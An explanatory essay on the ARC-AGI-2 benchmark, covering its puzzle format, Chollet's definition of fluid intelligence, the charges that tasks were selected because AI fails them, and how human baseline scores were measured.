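# ARC-AGI-2: a test of fluid intelligence, or a set of puzzles selected because language models fail them?

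## What ARC-AGI-2 is and what the dispute is about

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles for testing artificial intelligence. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with something like the breadth of human ability. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, released it on 24 March 2025. It succeeded ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet had published in 2019 and which used the same format. The makers say the puzzles test fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning rather than from learned knowledge.

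ARC-AGI-2 came out three months after OpenAI's o3 model scored highly on ARC-AGI-1. Critics object that the makers unfairly changed the standard after o3 did well, and that they picked the new puzzles because the AI systems of the day failed them. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen a long way. On 4 December 2026 the foundation published results in which four teams passed the competition's 85% target (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Whether this is progress in fluid intelligence depends on what the puzzles measure.

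### How a task works

A task consists of grids from one cell to 30 by 30, in up to ten colours. The solver typically sees two to five demonstration pairs. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to draw the matching output from scratch.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a toy example with two-by-two grids. In each of three demonstrations, the input has one coloured cell, and the output is the whole grid in that colour. The test input has its coloured cell in the bottom right corner. No demonstration input has a coloured cell there or uses that colour, so copying an earlier answer fails, but filling the grid with the cell's colour works.

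Under the rules in the puzzles' public repository, *ARC AGI 2*, a solver must work out the dimensions of the output grid and produce the exact output for every test input in a task. An answer with one wrong cell fails. Each solver, human or machine, has two attempts per test input, a rule known as pass@2. ARC Prize (2025) said in its launch announcement that it allows a second attempt because some tasks are openly ambiguous and take two guesses to settle, and because it reduces the effect of any mistakes in the data.

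Real ARC-AGI-2 tasks are much harder than the toy. In task b5ca7ac4, the input grid contains separate shapes, and the output stacks them at the left and right sides according to the colour of their outlines. A solver first has to see clusters of cells as objects and notice that they have moved sideways. The solver then has to find the property that determines which side each shape goes to, checking plausible candidates such as size, starting position and inner colour against the demonstrations. After finding that outline colour decides the side, the solver applies this rule to the shapes in the test grid and builds the stacks.

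*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark's technical report, calls this contextual rule application. According to the report, a system may spot the stacking but misread the condition that governs it. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks needed only one rule, such as "objects fall down".

### What the puzzles are meant to measure

The reasoning behind the format comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which argues that AI researchers measured skill at particular tasks and mistook it for intelligence. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game, which suggests they can learn other things too. A chess program's skill doesn't suggest this, because its programmers may have built the skill in or produced it with unlimited training data.

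Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Take two systems that start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks neither has met before. The more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. The definition also takes into account how far the test departs from the practice, which Chollet called generalization difficulty and expressed as a ratio:

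GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

Here T is the shortest program that solves all the practice examples, and S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given T. If the practice solution already works on the test, the ratio is zero and the task requires no adaptation. A ratio near one means that the solver has to build almost all of the test solution from scratch.

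Psychology has an older version of the same distinction. Raymond Cattell's theory separates crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired, from fluid intelligence. Chollet designed ARC to test only fluid intelligence, which is difficult in practice because every test requires some prior knowledge. If the puzzles used words or facts about the world, a model trained on vast amounts of text would have an advantage unrelated to reasoning.

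His solution was to allow only core knowledge, a few concepts that developmental psychologists think humans have from very early in life. For ARC, these are objects that hold together and persist, goal-directed behaviour, counting up to about ten, and simple geometry such as symmetry, rotation, and inside versus outside. A person and a machine should then start with roughly the same relevant knowledge.

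Chollet acknowledged gaps in this scheme. He gave no figure for the generalization difficulty of any ARC task, so the link between the formula and the puzzles is an argument about design, not a calculation. He conceded that scientists do not know exactly which knowledge is innate, and no one had shown that a high ARC score predicts success at anything else. That last gap still draws criticism. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition built so tightly around one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

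### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 result

Language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, even though developers had scaled up their base models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024. Brute-force program search, a much cruder method that tries very many short programs until one reproduces the examples, did better. It was the dominant technique among the successful entries in the first public competition, in 2020, whose winner scored 20% with program synthesis. By early 2024, the best score by any method was still only about 34%.

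In 2024, competitors turned to test-time adaptation, in which a system searches for a solution, or trains further, while it works on a given task. The winning team in that year's competition reached 53.5% this way. In December, OpenAI let the foundation test a preview version of o3, now usually called o3-preview. It was a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

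The foundation ran o3-preview at two settings on 100 semi-private tasks, which were not among the published puzzles. It scored about 76% with six samples per task, and about 88% with 1,024 samples and roughly 172 times the computing power. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the two settings cost $200 and $20,000 a task. These figures depend heavily on the price list used, because OpenAI never sold this version. The foundation's write-up, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), now puts them at $26 and $4,560, recalculated using a different model's prices. OpenAI had trained the system on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and the foundation had no version without that training to compare it with. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released to the public was different, and scored 53% at its medium setting.

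Chollet nonetheless called the result a genuine breakthrough. He compared earlier language models to a library of small programs. They could fetch and run one, he said, but could not combine several into a new program for an unfamiliar problem. He thought o3 could, and speculated that it probably did so by searching through many possible chains of reasoning.

Chollet said that passing ARC-AGI-1 meant a system had some fluid intelligence, but not that it was AGI. The foundation later described o3-preview as having gone from "zero to one" in fluid intelligence. The model still failed some tasks that people find very easy, and Chollet expected it to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, which was then in preparation.

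### The launch in March 2025

ARC-AGI-2 launched with 1,000 training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Its makers matched the evaluation sets for difficulty, so a system that has not overfitted to the published puzzles should score about the same on all three.

| Set | Tasks | Who has access | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Everyone | Teaching systems the format and core knowledge |
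| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | The foundation, and possibly companies whose hosted models it tests | Public leaderboard and provisional contest standings |
| Private evaluation | 120 | The foundation only | Final contest results |

The secrecy matters because a developer who can see a puzzle can solve it by hand and build the answer into the system. A commercial model runs on its owner's servers, so testing it means sending the puzzles to those servers. The foundation uses the semi-private set for these tests and keeps the private set only on the contest's own machines.

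The contest offered a grand prize of $700,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private set. ARC Prize's conditions excluded the big commercial models. Entries had to run without internet access at around $2.50 a task, and winners had to publish their code. A score of 85% on the public leaderboard, where those limits do not apply, would not have won the prize.

The foundation also began to report cost beside every score. It reasoned that brute-force search could eventually solve any ARC puzzle with unlimited money, and that such a solution would not be intelligent. At launch it listed its human testers at $17 a task and the cheaper setting of o3-preview at $200. But cost per task only roughly measures efficiency in Chollet's sense. His definition is mostly about how much data and practice went into the system beforehand, which the cost of answering largely leaves out.

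### Two separate charges

Critics accuse the test's makers of moving the goalposts. Within three months of o3 passing the first version, the makers released a harder one and declared that the real work lay ahead. Critics say that no success can ever count if every success leads to a new test. The makers answer that they began work on the second version in late 2021, three years before the o3 result, to fix faults in the first, and that they had never treated a pass as proof of AGI.

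The selection charge is that the content of the tasks was chosen because AI fails at it. ARC Prize says it designed new tasks for ARC-AGI-2 to challenge AI reasoning systems, after studying where those systems went wrong. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2*, a summary by an outside research group, also describes the new tasks as targeting weaknesses in current systems. If a puzzle is in the set because AI fails it, we learn little from the failure. ARC Prize answers that it set out to measure the gap between what is easy for people and what is hard for AI, and that each evaluation task had to be solved by at least two members of the public.

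Either charge could be true without the other. Even if work on the test began in 2021, its makers could have chosen the final puzzles with the models of 2024 in mind. They could also have rushed the test out in response to o3 using only puzzles that nobody had tried on a model.

The strict version of the selection charge is that ARC-AGI-2 was built by adversarial filtering, which means keeping only the items that a chosen AI system gets wrong. Suppose a team writes 300 puzzles and a model solves 180 of them. If the team publishes only the other 120, the model scores zero on the test, even though it solved 60% of the puzzles the team wrote. An equally good model that fails different puzzles might solve many of the 120. This filtering also tends to keep broken puzzles, since a model will usually fail a puzzle that has no clear answer.

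Writing new puzzles around a known weakness is milder than selecting puzzles because models fail them. A low score then does show that the weakness is real, but not how much it matters outside the test.

The record of how the makers designed and chose the tasks can establish when the work began, which puzzles they removed and why, and whether they ever required a model to fail a puzzle before keeping it, but it cannot establish that the remaining puzzles measure fluid intelligence. A test can fail to measure what its designers intended.

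The claim that the puzzles are easy for people has to be tested on people. Such tests can show how often an ordinary person succeeds and can help expose puzzles with more than one defensible answer, but they cannot explain why a machine fails. *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim, arguing that the foundation's presentation makes ARC-AGI-2 look easier for people than it is. If people also struggle, the gap between people and machines that the makers say they are measuring is smaller.

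The scores of AI systems since the launch help show whether ARC-AGI-2 was hard only for the models available in early 2025. The makers could not have selected puzzles against systems that did not yet exist, so a long run of failures by later models would have counted in the test's favour. A rise in scores is harder to interpret, because better reasoning about new problems and heavy practice on puzzles of the same type could both produce correct grids. *PotARCin* (2026) addresses this problem for ARC-AGI-1, which it describes as nearly saturated, meaning that top scores are now so high that the test barely separates one system from another. *PotARCin* checks whether a model that has produced the right output can also use the puzzle's rule in closely related applications.

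## How the tasks were designed and chosen

Chollet and colleagues tested 1,417 candidate puzzles on members of the public, but the three ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets together hold only 360. The foundation's staff and partners wrote many of the candidates for the new test. Others came from unused reserves, and some from ARC-AGI-1.

### From candidates to evaluation sets

Chollet and colleagues deliberately made more puzzles than they needed, because they expected to reject many and each extra puzzle added little to the cost of a session with human testers. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people, working independently, solved it within two attempts. About a third of the candidates had several test inputs, and for these, solving one input was enough at this stage. They put the puzzles that too few people solved in reserve, and have suggested that these could one day be used for an even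 harder test.

The makers also moved puzzles that most people solved easily into the training set. This probably made the evaluation sets harder for machines too, even if nobody looked at a machine's answers. Puzzles that people solve at a glance tend to depend on one simple rule, and reasoning models handled those well.

Reviewers then looked for near-duplicates by comparing the surviving puzzles on screen and flagging any pair that a single program could probably solve. They discussed the flagged pairs and settled on a list without overlaps.

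The makers divided the puzzles into three sets and matched their average difficulty to within one percentage point. Difficulty here means the share of people who got a puzzle completely right. They put most of the new puzzles in the hidden sets, since puzzles that were already public could not be made secret. Sets that are equally hard for people may therefore not be equally hard for machines, because the hidden sets contain more of the puzzles written with AI's weaknesses in mind.

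### Where AI results came in

The makers describe using AI results in three ways. Only one was to filter out tasks, and that filter was aimed at program search, not language models. According to the changelog ARC Prize published at launch, they removed every task that any entrant had solved in the 2020 contest. When the makers pooled all the entries, they found that the teams had together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly through brute-force program search.

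Removing tasks that brute-force program search can solve is adversarial filtering in the strict sense. The makers argue that such tasks reward computing power and give no information about progress towards AGI. Language models played no direct part in the filtering, but it probably removed some tasks they would have found easy, since a puzzle that a very short program can solve is likely to be simple for them too.

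The makers also wrote new puzzles around weaknesses they had found by studying reasoning models. ARC Prize named three, one of which is difficulty with symbols. In task e3721c99, coloured rectangles with holes in them serve as a key: each gives the colour for shapes with the same number of holes. Models tried symmetry and mirroring, and even noticed elements that connected parts of the grid, but they did not treat the rectangles as standing for anything.

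Models also struggle with rules that interact. In task 898e7135, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each one into a hole of the same shape. In task cbebaa4b, each object's position depends on the one placed before it, so it is almost impossible to work out where the last one goes without placing all the others. Models consistently found and applied the rules in tasks with only one or very few.

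The remaining weakness is with rules that change according to context, as in the stacking puzzle where outline colour determines the side.

All three are general features of reasoning, which counts in the makers' favour. We would have learned much less from a failure if the puzzles had exploited some quirk in the way language models read grids. But Chollet and colleagues also gave the new puzzles larger grids and more objects, which may have made them harder to read as well as harder to reason about, particularly for a model that receives a grid as a long string of numbers.

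The third use of AI results is the least clearly described. On the benchmark's web page, Chollet and colleagues write that they calibrated the three sets through human testing "and existing AI testing". The calibration was meant to make the sets equally hard, so they may have checked that models scored about the same on each. In the technical report, they mention only human accuracy at this step, and they don't explain in either place what the AI testing involved.

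In the report, the makers never describe dropping a task because a language model had solved it. Since they openly describe the filter based on the 2020 contest, this omission is some evidence against the strict version of the selection charge. However, they could have filtered tasks this way. ARC Prize introduced its example puzzles at the launch as ones that no frontier reasoning system had solved, so it knew how models had done on individual tasks. In their May 2025 summary, Chollet and colleagues also describe the tasks as targeting what is "feasible for humans but still out of reach for AI".

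Model scores on the rejected candidates would be strong evidence of whether the makers chose tasks because AI models fail them, but the report does not include those scores. If the models of early 2025 failed the rejected tasks as often as they failed published tasks that people find equally hard, the makers probably did not select for AI failure.

### What filtering does to a test

Filtering a test against one model lowers that model's score and can also make it look worse than an equally able model. Suppose models A and B each solve 500 of 1,000 puzzles, and the test makers keep only the 500 that A failed. If B solves 150 of those, A scores 0% and B scores 30%. If the makers had filtered against B instead, the two scores would have been swapped.

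A better model can also score below a worse one on the filtered test. Suppose model C solves every puzzle that A solves and 100 more. C is the best of the three models, but it scores below B on the filtered test.

| Model | Solved, of all 1,000 | Solved, of the 500 that A failed | Score on the filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| C | 600 | 100 | 20% |

Researchers who build language tests faced this problem several years earlier. By around 2020, models scored so high on the standard tests that some researchers began building new ones from the models' mistakes. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a test of whether one statement follows from another, is a strict case. People wrote examples while a model tried to answer them, and the final test set included only those that the model got wrong and human checkers had confirmed.

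Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that collecting items on which models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can top the leaderboard by making different errors from the old one, without making fewer, as B does in the example. Bowman and Dahl also warned that filtering can remove items that test skills the task requires, because the filtering model already has those skills.

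Experiments also showed this effect. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four existing language datasets against each of 18 models in turn. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering against the strongest model. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model did especially badly when the filter was built on the same pretrained model. Human annotators also disagreed on a disproportionate number of the surviving examples.

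ARC-AGI-2 has some protection against puzzles with no clear answer, because two people working independently are unlikely to draw exactly the same grid for such a puzzle.

The early scores also don't suggest that the makers filtered against one particular model. In May 2025, the released version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry from the 2024 contest, built by a separate team, scored 56% and 2.5%. If the makers had filtered against o3 alone, the contest entry's score should have fallen less. This is weak evidence, because Chollet and colleagues treat scores under 5% as mostly noise, and because systems based on language models may fail many of the same puzzles.

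### The 4% estimate for o3-preview

The best public clue about how the tasks were selected is an estimate in the launch announcement. ARC Prize could not yet run o3-preview on the new puzzles, so it used the ARC-AGI-1 tasks it had carried over into ARC-AGI-2 to estimate that the model's lower-compute setting would score about 4%. The same setting had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1.

If 4% is the share of the carried-over tasks that o3-preview had solved, the makers did not carry over a random sample. The model had solved about 76 of the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. If the makers had picked just ten of those 100 at random, the chance that the model had failed all ten would have been about one in nine million.

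Removing the tasks open to brute force can't by itself explain o3-preview's drop to 4%. If 49 of the 100 tasks were open to brute force, the same share as in the 2020 contest, and o3-preview had solved all of them, it would still have solved 27 of the remaining 51, or 53%. Lowering its score to 4% would also require removing nearly all of those 27 tasks while keeping most of the ones it failed.

Moving easy puzzles to the training set may have removed some more. But in the launch figures, people averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and 64% on ARC-AGI-1, so the new sets were not much harder for them.

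The makers had o3-preview's results three months before the launch and may have kept old tasks because it had failed them. Or they may have kept tasks with several interacting rules, knowing that models in general struggled with these, without looking at o3-preview's answers. Either approach would have had much the same effect on its score.

The 4% may also not be a simple pass rate. ARC Prize labelled it an in-progress estimate from partial results and did not say how many tasks it had carried over. If ARC Prize counted every new task as a failure, 4% would mean about five solved out of 120, and o3-preview could have done much better than 4% on the old tasks. Even on the least favourable reading, the estimate concerns only the old tasks.

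Shortly after the launch, two writers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about how much it would matter if the makers had selected for AI failure. In *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, Yarrow (2025) had cited ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of how weak AI models still were. A commenter, calebp, replied that the puzzles seemed "very adversarially selected", so it was unclear whether failing them pointed to a significant weakness. Yarrow answered that a model that generalizes well should cope with the puzzles whether it was released before or after they were, and that needing special training for them itself shows poor generalization. calebp accepted this as weak evidence.

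calebp offered no evidence about how the makers chose the puzzles. But the doubt about how much the failures matter applies even if they only wrote puzzles around known weaknesses. Yarrow was content with that. Yarrow urged other researchers to build more tests of things that people can do nearly 100% of the time and AI almost never. On this view, selecting for AI failure is the purpose of the exercise, and the result is a guide to what needs work. It is a poor measure of how able a model is overall.

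### Whether the goalposts moved

By Chollet and colleagues' account, ARC-AGI-2 was well under way before anyone knew that ARC-AGI-1 was about to be beaten, which partly rebuts the charge that they moved the goalposts. They say that they began work on it in late 2021, after the 2020 contest had shown how far brute force could get. They held their first session with human testers in November 2024, a month before the o3-preview result.

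The decision to replace ARC-AGI-1 was not a response to o3, but models of o3's generation had a considerable influence on the new puzzles. Some of the faults that the makers give as reasons for the new version came to light only after 2021. One is the risk of leaks. By the end of 2024, contestants had received an estimated 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and each score could reveal a little about them. The makers must also have set their design targets late, because reasoning models appeared only in the second half of 2024 and nobody could have studied their failures much before then.

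Critics also complain that the makers changed what a pass was supposed to mean. On 6 January 2025, less than three weeks after o3-preview's result, Chollet wrote that ARC-AGI-1 was the simplest possible assessment of fluid intelligence (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that passing it "says rather little" about how close a system is to human intelligence.

In the comments on *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, one reader argued that Chollet "has shifted the goal posts a bit" since 2019, quoting his original paper and the June 2024 announcement of the ARC Prize. Yarrow replied that the quotation from the announcement was Mike Knoop's, and that Chollet had stressed in an interview that month that even children could do the tasks. The interview is better evidence than the January post because it came before o3. But saying that children can do the tasks is not quite the same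 as saying in advance that a machine's success on them would mean little.

### Defining AGI by what is left

At the launch, ARC Prize said that it looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and that we will have AGI when it can find no more of them. Two months earlier, ARC Prize (2025) had said that future versions of the benchmark would focus on shrinking the gap between what is easy for people and what is hard for AI towards zero.

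The requirement that people find the tasks easy mostly answers the objection that such a definition is circular. The objection is that AI falls short because it fails the tests, while the makers choose the tests because AI fails them. But whether people find a puzzle easy does not depend on any AI system, so the makers could search honestly and find no tasks that qualify.

The objection that the process never ends is harder to answer. Bowman and Dahl remark that any model that makes errors could be given a benchmark made up entirely of those errors. A machine that works very differently from a human brain might outdo people at almost everything and still fail at some odd task that a child can do. By the foundation's definition, it would not be AGI. Nobody can check every possible task, so "no more tasks" can only mean that the makers have stopped finding them, which depends partly on how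 hard they look.

Yarrow replied that the tests were never meant to detect AGI, which defends them but gives up the definition. Each version, Yarrow said, checks for a modest step forward, and even a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 would not show that a system was AGI.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the next version, similarly concedes that the gap is "definitionally a moving target". It then defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This second definition is better because it does not mention the benchmark, so results on the puzzles can be evidence about whether a system has AGI without settling the matter by definition.

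### ARC-AGI-3 and after

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, a year and a day after ARC-AGI-2. It replaces the static puzzles with turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI.

The developers again describe a human filter and a machine filter. At least two of the ten people who tried each game had to complete it. The developers also capped the chance of winning a level with random moves at one in 10,000, with some leeway for the introductory levels. As with ARC-AGI-2, they describe no step that removes a game because a language model had won it.

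Supporters can point out that the foundation was building the successor, ARC-AGI-3, long before models were close to solving ARC-AGI-2. It ran a preview contest with early ARC-AGI-3 games in July and August 2025, only two months after reporting that no leading model scored above 5% on ARC-AGI-2.

The makers also gave a technical reason for moving on. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the public and hidden puzzles of the earlier versions were so alike that a developer could have a model generate millions of similar ones, check the answers automatically and train on the results. The makers believe this happened with both versions, intentionally or not. They made 2026 the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest and guaranteed the grand prize to the best team.

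But a critic could point out that as AI scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose, the makers attributed part of the improvement to overfitting and released a new test on which AI scored almost nothing. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported that the makers had already begun work on a fourth version and planned a fifth, with yearly releases for the next two years if AI progress warranted them.

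The foundation announced ARC-AGI as a series and never said that any version would be the last, so releasing new versions doesn't break a promise. But it also means that success on any one version won't settle much about whether AI has closed the gap with people. How long each version lasts may be more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years. On ARC-AGI-2, no team reached the 85% target in the 2025 contest, but four passed it in the 2026 contest, about 20 months after the launch. If the gap is closing, AI systems should solve ARC-AGI-3 and ARC-AGI-4 faster still, and the makers should find it harder each time to design a replacement that is easy for people but hard for AI.

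## What the tests on people show

The foundation lists a human score of 100% for ARC-AGI-2, which means that at least two of the people who tried each puzzle solved it. No one person scored 100%, and on average people solved about 60% of the puzzles they tried. Both figures come from tests that the makers ran on members of the public.

### The study

Chollet and colleagues held three rounds of testing between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly in San Diego. Participants worked alone at computers in a conference room, up to 34 at a time. Each took a short survey and a tutorial, then worked through a random selection of candidate puzzles. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle solved.

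407 people took part in 515 sessions. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, and 8,277 of those attempts (62%) were successful. The median time spent on an input was 2.3 minutes. Any look at a puzzle that lasted more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so giving up on a hard puzzle after ten seconds counted as a failure.

For a puzzle to enter the evaluation sets, at least two people each had to solve one or more of its test inputs within two attempts. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that 45 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles have more than one test input. An AI system that solves only some of a puzzle's inputs gets partial credit, because its score is the average fraction of inputs solved per puzzle, as *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) explains. If two people solve the first of a puzzle's two inputs and nobody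 solves the second, the puzzle still meets the requirement, but an AI system with the same answers gets half a point. Chollet and colleagues also write that two testers "completed every task" in the evaluation sets, which may mean that they solved every input, though the wording is unclear.

Chollet and colleagues say they set the bar to make sure that people could solve each puzzle. Meeting it is reasonably good evidence that a puzzle can be solved without special training, but not that most people can solve it.

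### Why there are so many human scores

| Score | What it measures | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved | ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets |
| 75% | Success rate on each task, averaged over tasks | ARC-AGI-2 after selection |
| 66% | Attempts at test inputs that succeeded | ARC-AGI-2 after selection |
| 62% | Attempts at test inputs that succeeded | All candidates, including rejected ones |
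| 60% | Average human score given at launch | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set |
| 98% | Score of the better of two individuals | ARC-AGI-1 private set |
| 64% | Average score of online workers | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set |

The 75% and the 66% can both be right. Suppose two people try an easy puzzle and both solve it, while ten people try a hard one and four solve it. The average of the two success rates is 70%, but only six of the twelve attempts, or 50%, succeeded.

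Chollet and colleagues have not described the 66% consistently. In the May 2025 version of their report, it is the share of attempted tasks that the average test-taker solved. In the January 2026 version, it is the share of all attempted test inputs that people solved. Either way, it may include puzzles from the easier training set. The 60% is more useful for comparison with AI because, according to ARC Prize's note to the launch table, it refers to the semi-private set, which the foundation also uses to test commercial models. But ARC Prize published the figure before testing had finished.

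The 98% for ARC-AGI-1 is one person's score on a whole test, while the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 combines different people's results. Two people tried ARC-AGI-1's private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. ARC Prize says that together they solved them all, so the equivalent of ARC-AGI-2's 100% is the pair's combined 100%. The ARC-AGI-2 study produced no individual score on a whole test. Its participants each tried about 33 test inputs, on average, from the whole pool of candidates.

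The launch table put the 98% and the 100% in the same row, which made the new test look slightly easier for people than the old one. Other researchers have since repeated these figures without the qualifications. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), for instance, gives 98% as the success rate of human participants in general on ARC-AGI-1. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* treats the difference between an AI system's score and 100% as how far the system falls short of human performance. A fair comparison with the human panel would pool several AI systems and count a puzzle as solved if any two of them had solved it.

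The two averages in the launch table, 60% and 64%, are more comparable, but the studies behind them still differed. The 64% is from *H-ARC* (2024), which recruited 1,729 people online and counted only the first test input of each task. Those people worked under different conditions from the volunteers in San Diego, so the small difference between the averages is weak evidence of which test is harder.

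### The 53% estimate

The LessWrong post that disputes the foundation's presentation estimates that the average person scores about 53% on the semi-private set, or lower. The estimate relies on a chart in the technical report, read as showing that about 4.8 people solved the average puzzle in that set. The foundation had said that about nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and 4.8 out of nine is 53%.

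The number of testers per task is the weak point, because the foundation's own figures disagree. The May 2025 summary gives an average of 9–10, while the later report gives a range of two to ten. The foundation may have reached "9–10" by counting a person twice for trying two inputs of the same puzzle. The 13,405 attempts average 9.5 for each of the 1,417 candidate puzzles, but many puzzles had more than one test input, and the average for each of the 1,848 inputs is only 7.3.

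The chart shows how many people solved each test input, so 7.3 is probably the better divisor. It gives 66% rather than 53%. This assumes that the semi-private inputs had about as many testers as the rest, which they may not have. The foundation has released data from the human tests, and a count of testers per input would help to check this. 53% looks too low, and the foundation's own 60% is a reasonable working figure.

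The foundation's figures for time also differ. Greg Kamradt, its president, said in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that people may need "a minute or two" per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues give an average of 2.3 minutes in their summary and 2.7 in their report, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives about five. Some of the difference may come from mixing medians with averages, or times per input with times per task. But a typical evaluation task has about 1.4 inputs, so 2.7 minutes per input is still less than four minutes per task. The five-minute figure may cover only the harder puzzles.

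### How very hard puzzles can pass

Some puzzles that few people can solve will pass the two-person bar by luck. Suppose only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, and nine people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is one minus the chance that nobody does and the chance that exactly one does:

1 − (8/9)^9 − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)^8 ≈ 1 − 0.35 − 0.39 = 0.26

So about 26% of such puzzles would get in. With seven testers, 18% would.

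| Share of people who can solve the puzzle | Chance of passing with nine testers | Chance of passing with seven testers |
|---|---|---|
| One in nine | 26% | 18% |
| One in three | 86% | 74% |
| One in two | 98% | 94% |

The number of very hard puzzles that got in this way depends on how many the makers tested. The LessWrong author estimates from the same chart that over 300 candidates missed the bar, so the makers probably tested many very hard ones.

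Luck also inflates the measured success rates. A puzzle passes only if at least two testers solve it. Suppose one person in nine can solve a puzzle, and nine testers try it. If it passes, its recorded success rate is at least 22%, twice the true rate. A new group would probably do somewhat worse on the selected puzzles than the original testers.

For ARC-AGI-3, which uses the same two-person rule, the foundation has published results for each of the 25 public games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of 14 completed another, and two of 12 completed a third. Across all 25 games, people won 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which is still correct under the two-person rule.

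### Ambiguous puzzles and skipped ones

A low success rate can also mean that a puzzle has more than one defensible answer. A few examples never completely determine a rule, so the designer has to rely on people finding one rule more natural than the others. In *ARCANA*, a puzzle set inspired by ARC-AGI-2, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) explicitly define the correct rule as the one most natural to humans when several fit the examples.

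The two-person bar screens out puzzles with no natural answer much better than puzzles with two. If half the testers see one rule and half see the other, the puzzle will almost certainly pass. Agreement between people also doesn't prove that a puzzle has a single right answer. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), a study using puzzles adapted from ARC-AGI-1, notes that people can converge on the same wrong solution.

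The test allows two attempts, so a solver who notices both readings of an ambiguous puzzle can submit both, but even a perfect solver would fail a third of the time on puzzles with three equally good readings. Those puzzles can't make up much of the test, since four teams have now passed 85%.

The makers also found wrong cells in a few of the demonstration grids. They corrected these and say the errors had not stopped people from solving the puzzles.

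The pay scheme may have lowered the human scores by encouraging testers to skip hard puzzles. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved puzzle. On average, they solved about 16 test inputs in a session, or one every five to six minutes. Someone who spent ten minutes on a hard puzzle would usually have earned less than by moving on, even if they solved it.

The foundation saw this in its ARC-AGI-3 tests, which also paid $5 per success. A small group of participants rushed through the games, abandoning hard ones to try more of the easy ones. The developers excluded their sessions. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues report only that most people worked through the puzzles in order and sometimes went back to one they had missed. If many people gave up early, the 60% understates what they could do with more time and a reason to persist.

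### Whether the puzzles measure fluid intelligence in people

Chollet and colleagues, who made the test, asked participants about their occupation, industry, technical experience, programming skill, mathematical background and aptitude for puzzles. None of these had a clear, statistically significant relationship with performance. They conclude that the puzzles test general problem-solving rather than specialist knowledge.

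The finding does support the second half of that conclusion. With 407 participants, a large advantage for programmers or mathematicians would probably have shown up. Such an advantage would have been a serious problem for a test meant to require only core knowledge.

The lack of a link with occupation is much weaker evidence that the puzzles measure fluid intelligence. A test of how carefully people copy coloured squares might also show no such link. And if mathematical work attracts people who reason well about unfamiliar problems, they should have at least a modest advantage on a good test of fluid intelligence. The makers may have missed such an advantage because people judge their own skills poorly, or because each person's score was based on only about 33 attempts at puzzles of varying difficulty.

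The makers also found that faster participants tended to be more accurate. This suggests that the scores reflected differences in ability or effort, not just luck.

Researchers usually validate a new reasoning test by giving people the new test alongside established ones and checking whether the same people do well on both. For ARC, the obvious choice is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the missing piece of a visual pattern. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, say that, to their knowledge, nobody has shown that ARC scores correlate with fluid intelligence or with general intelligence as psychologists measure them. They think some correlation is plausible because the puzzles resemble Raven's.
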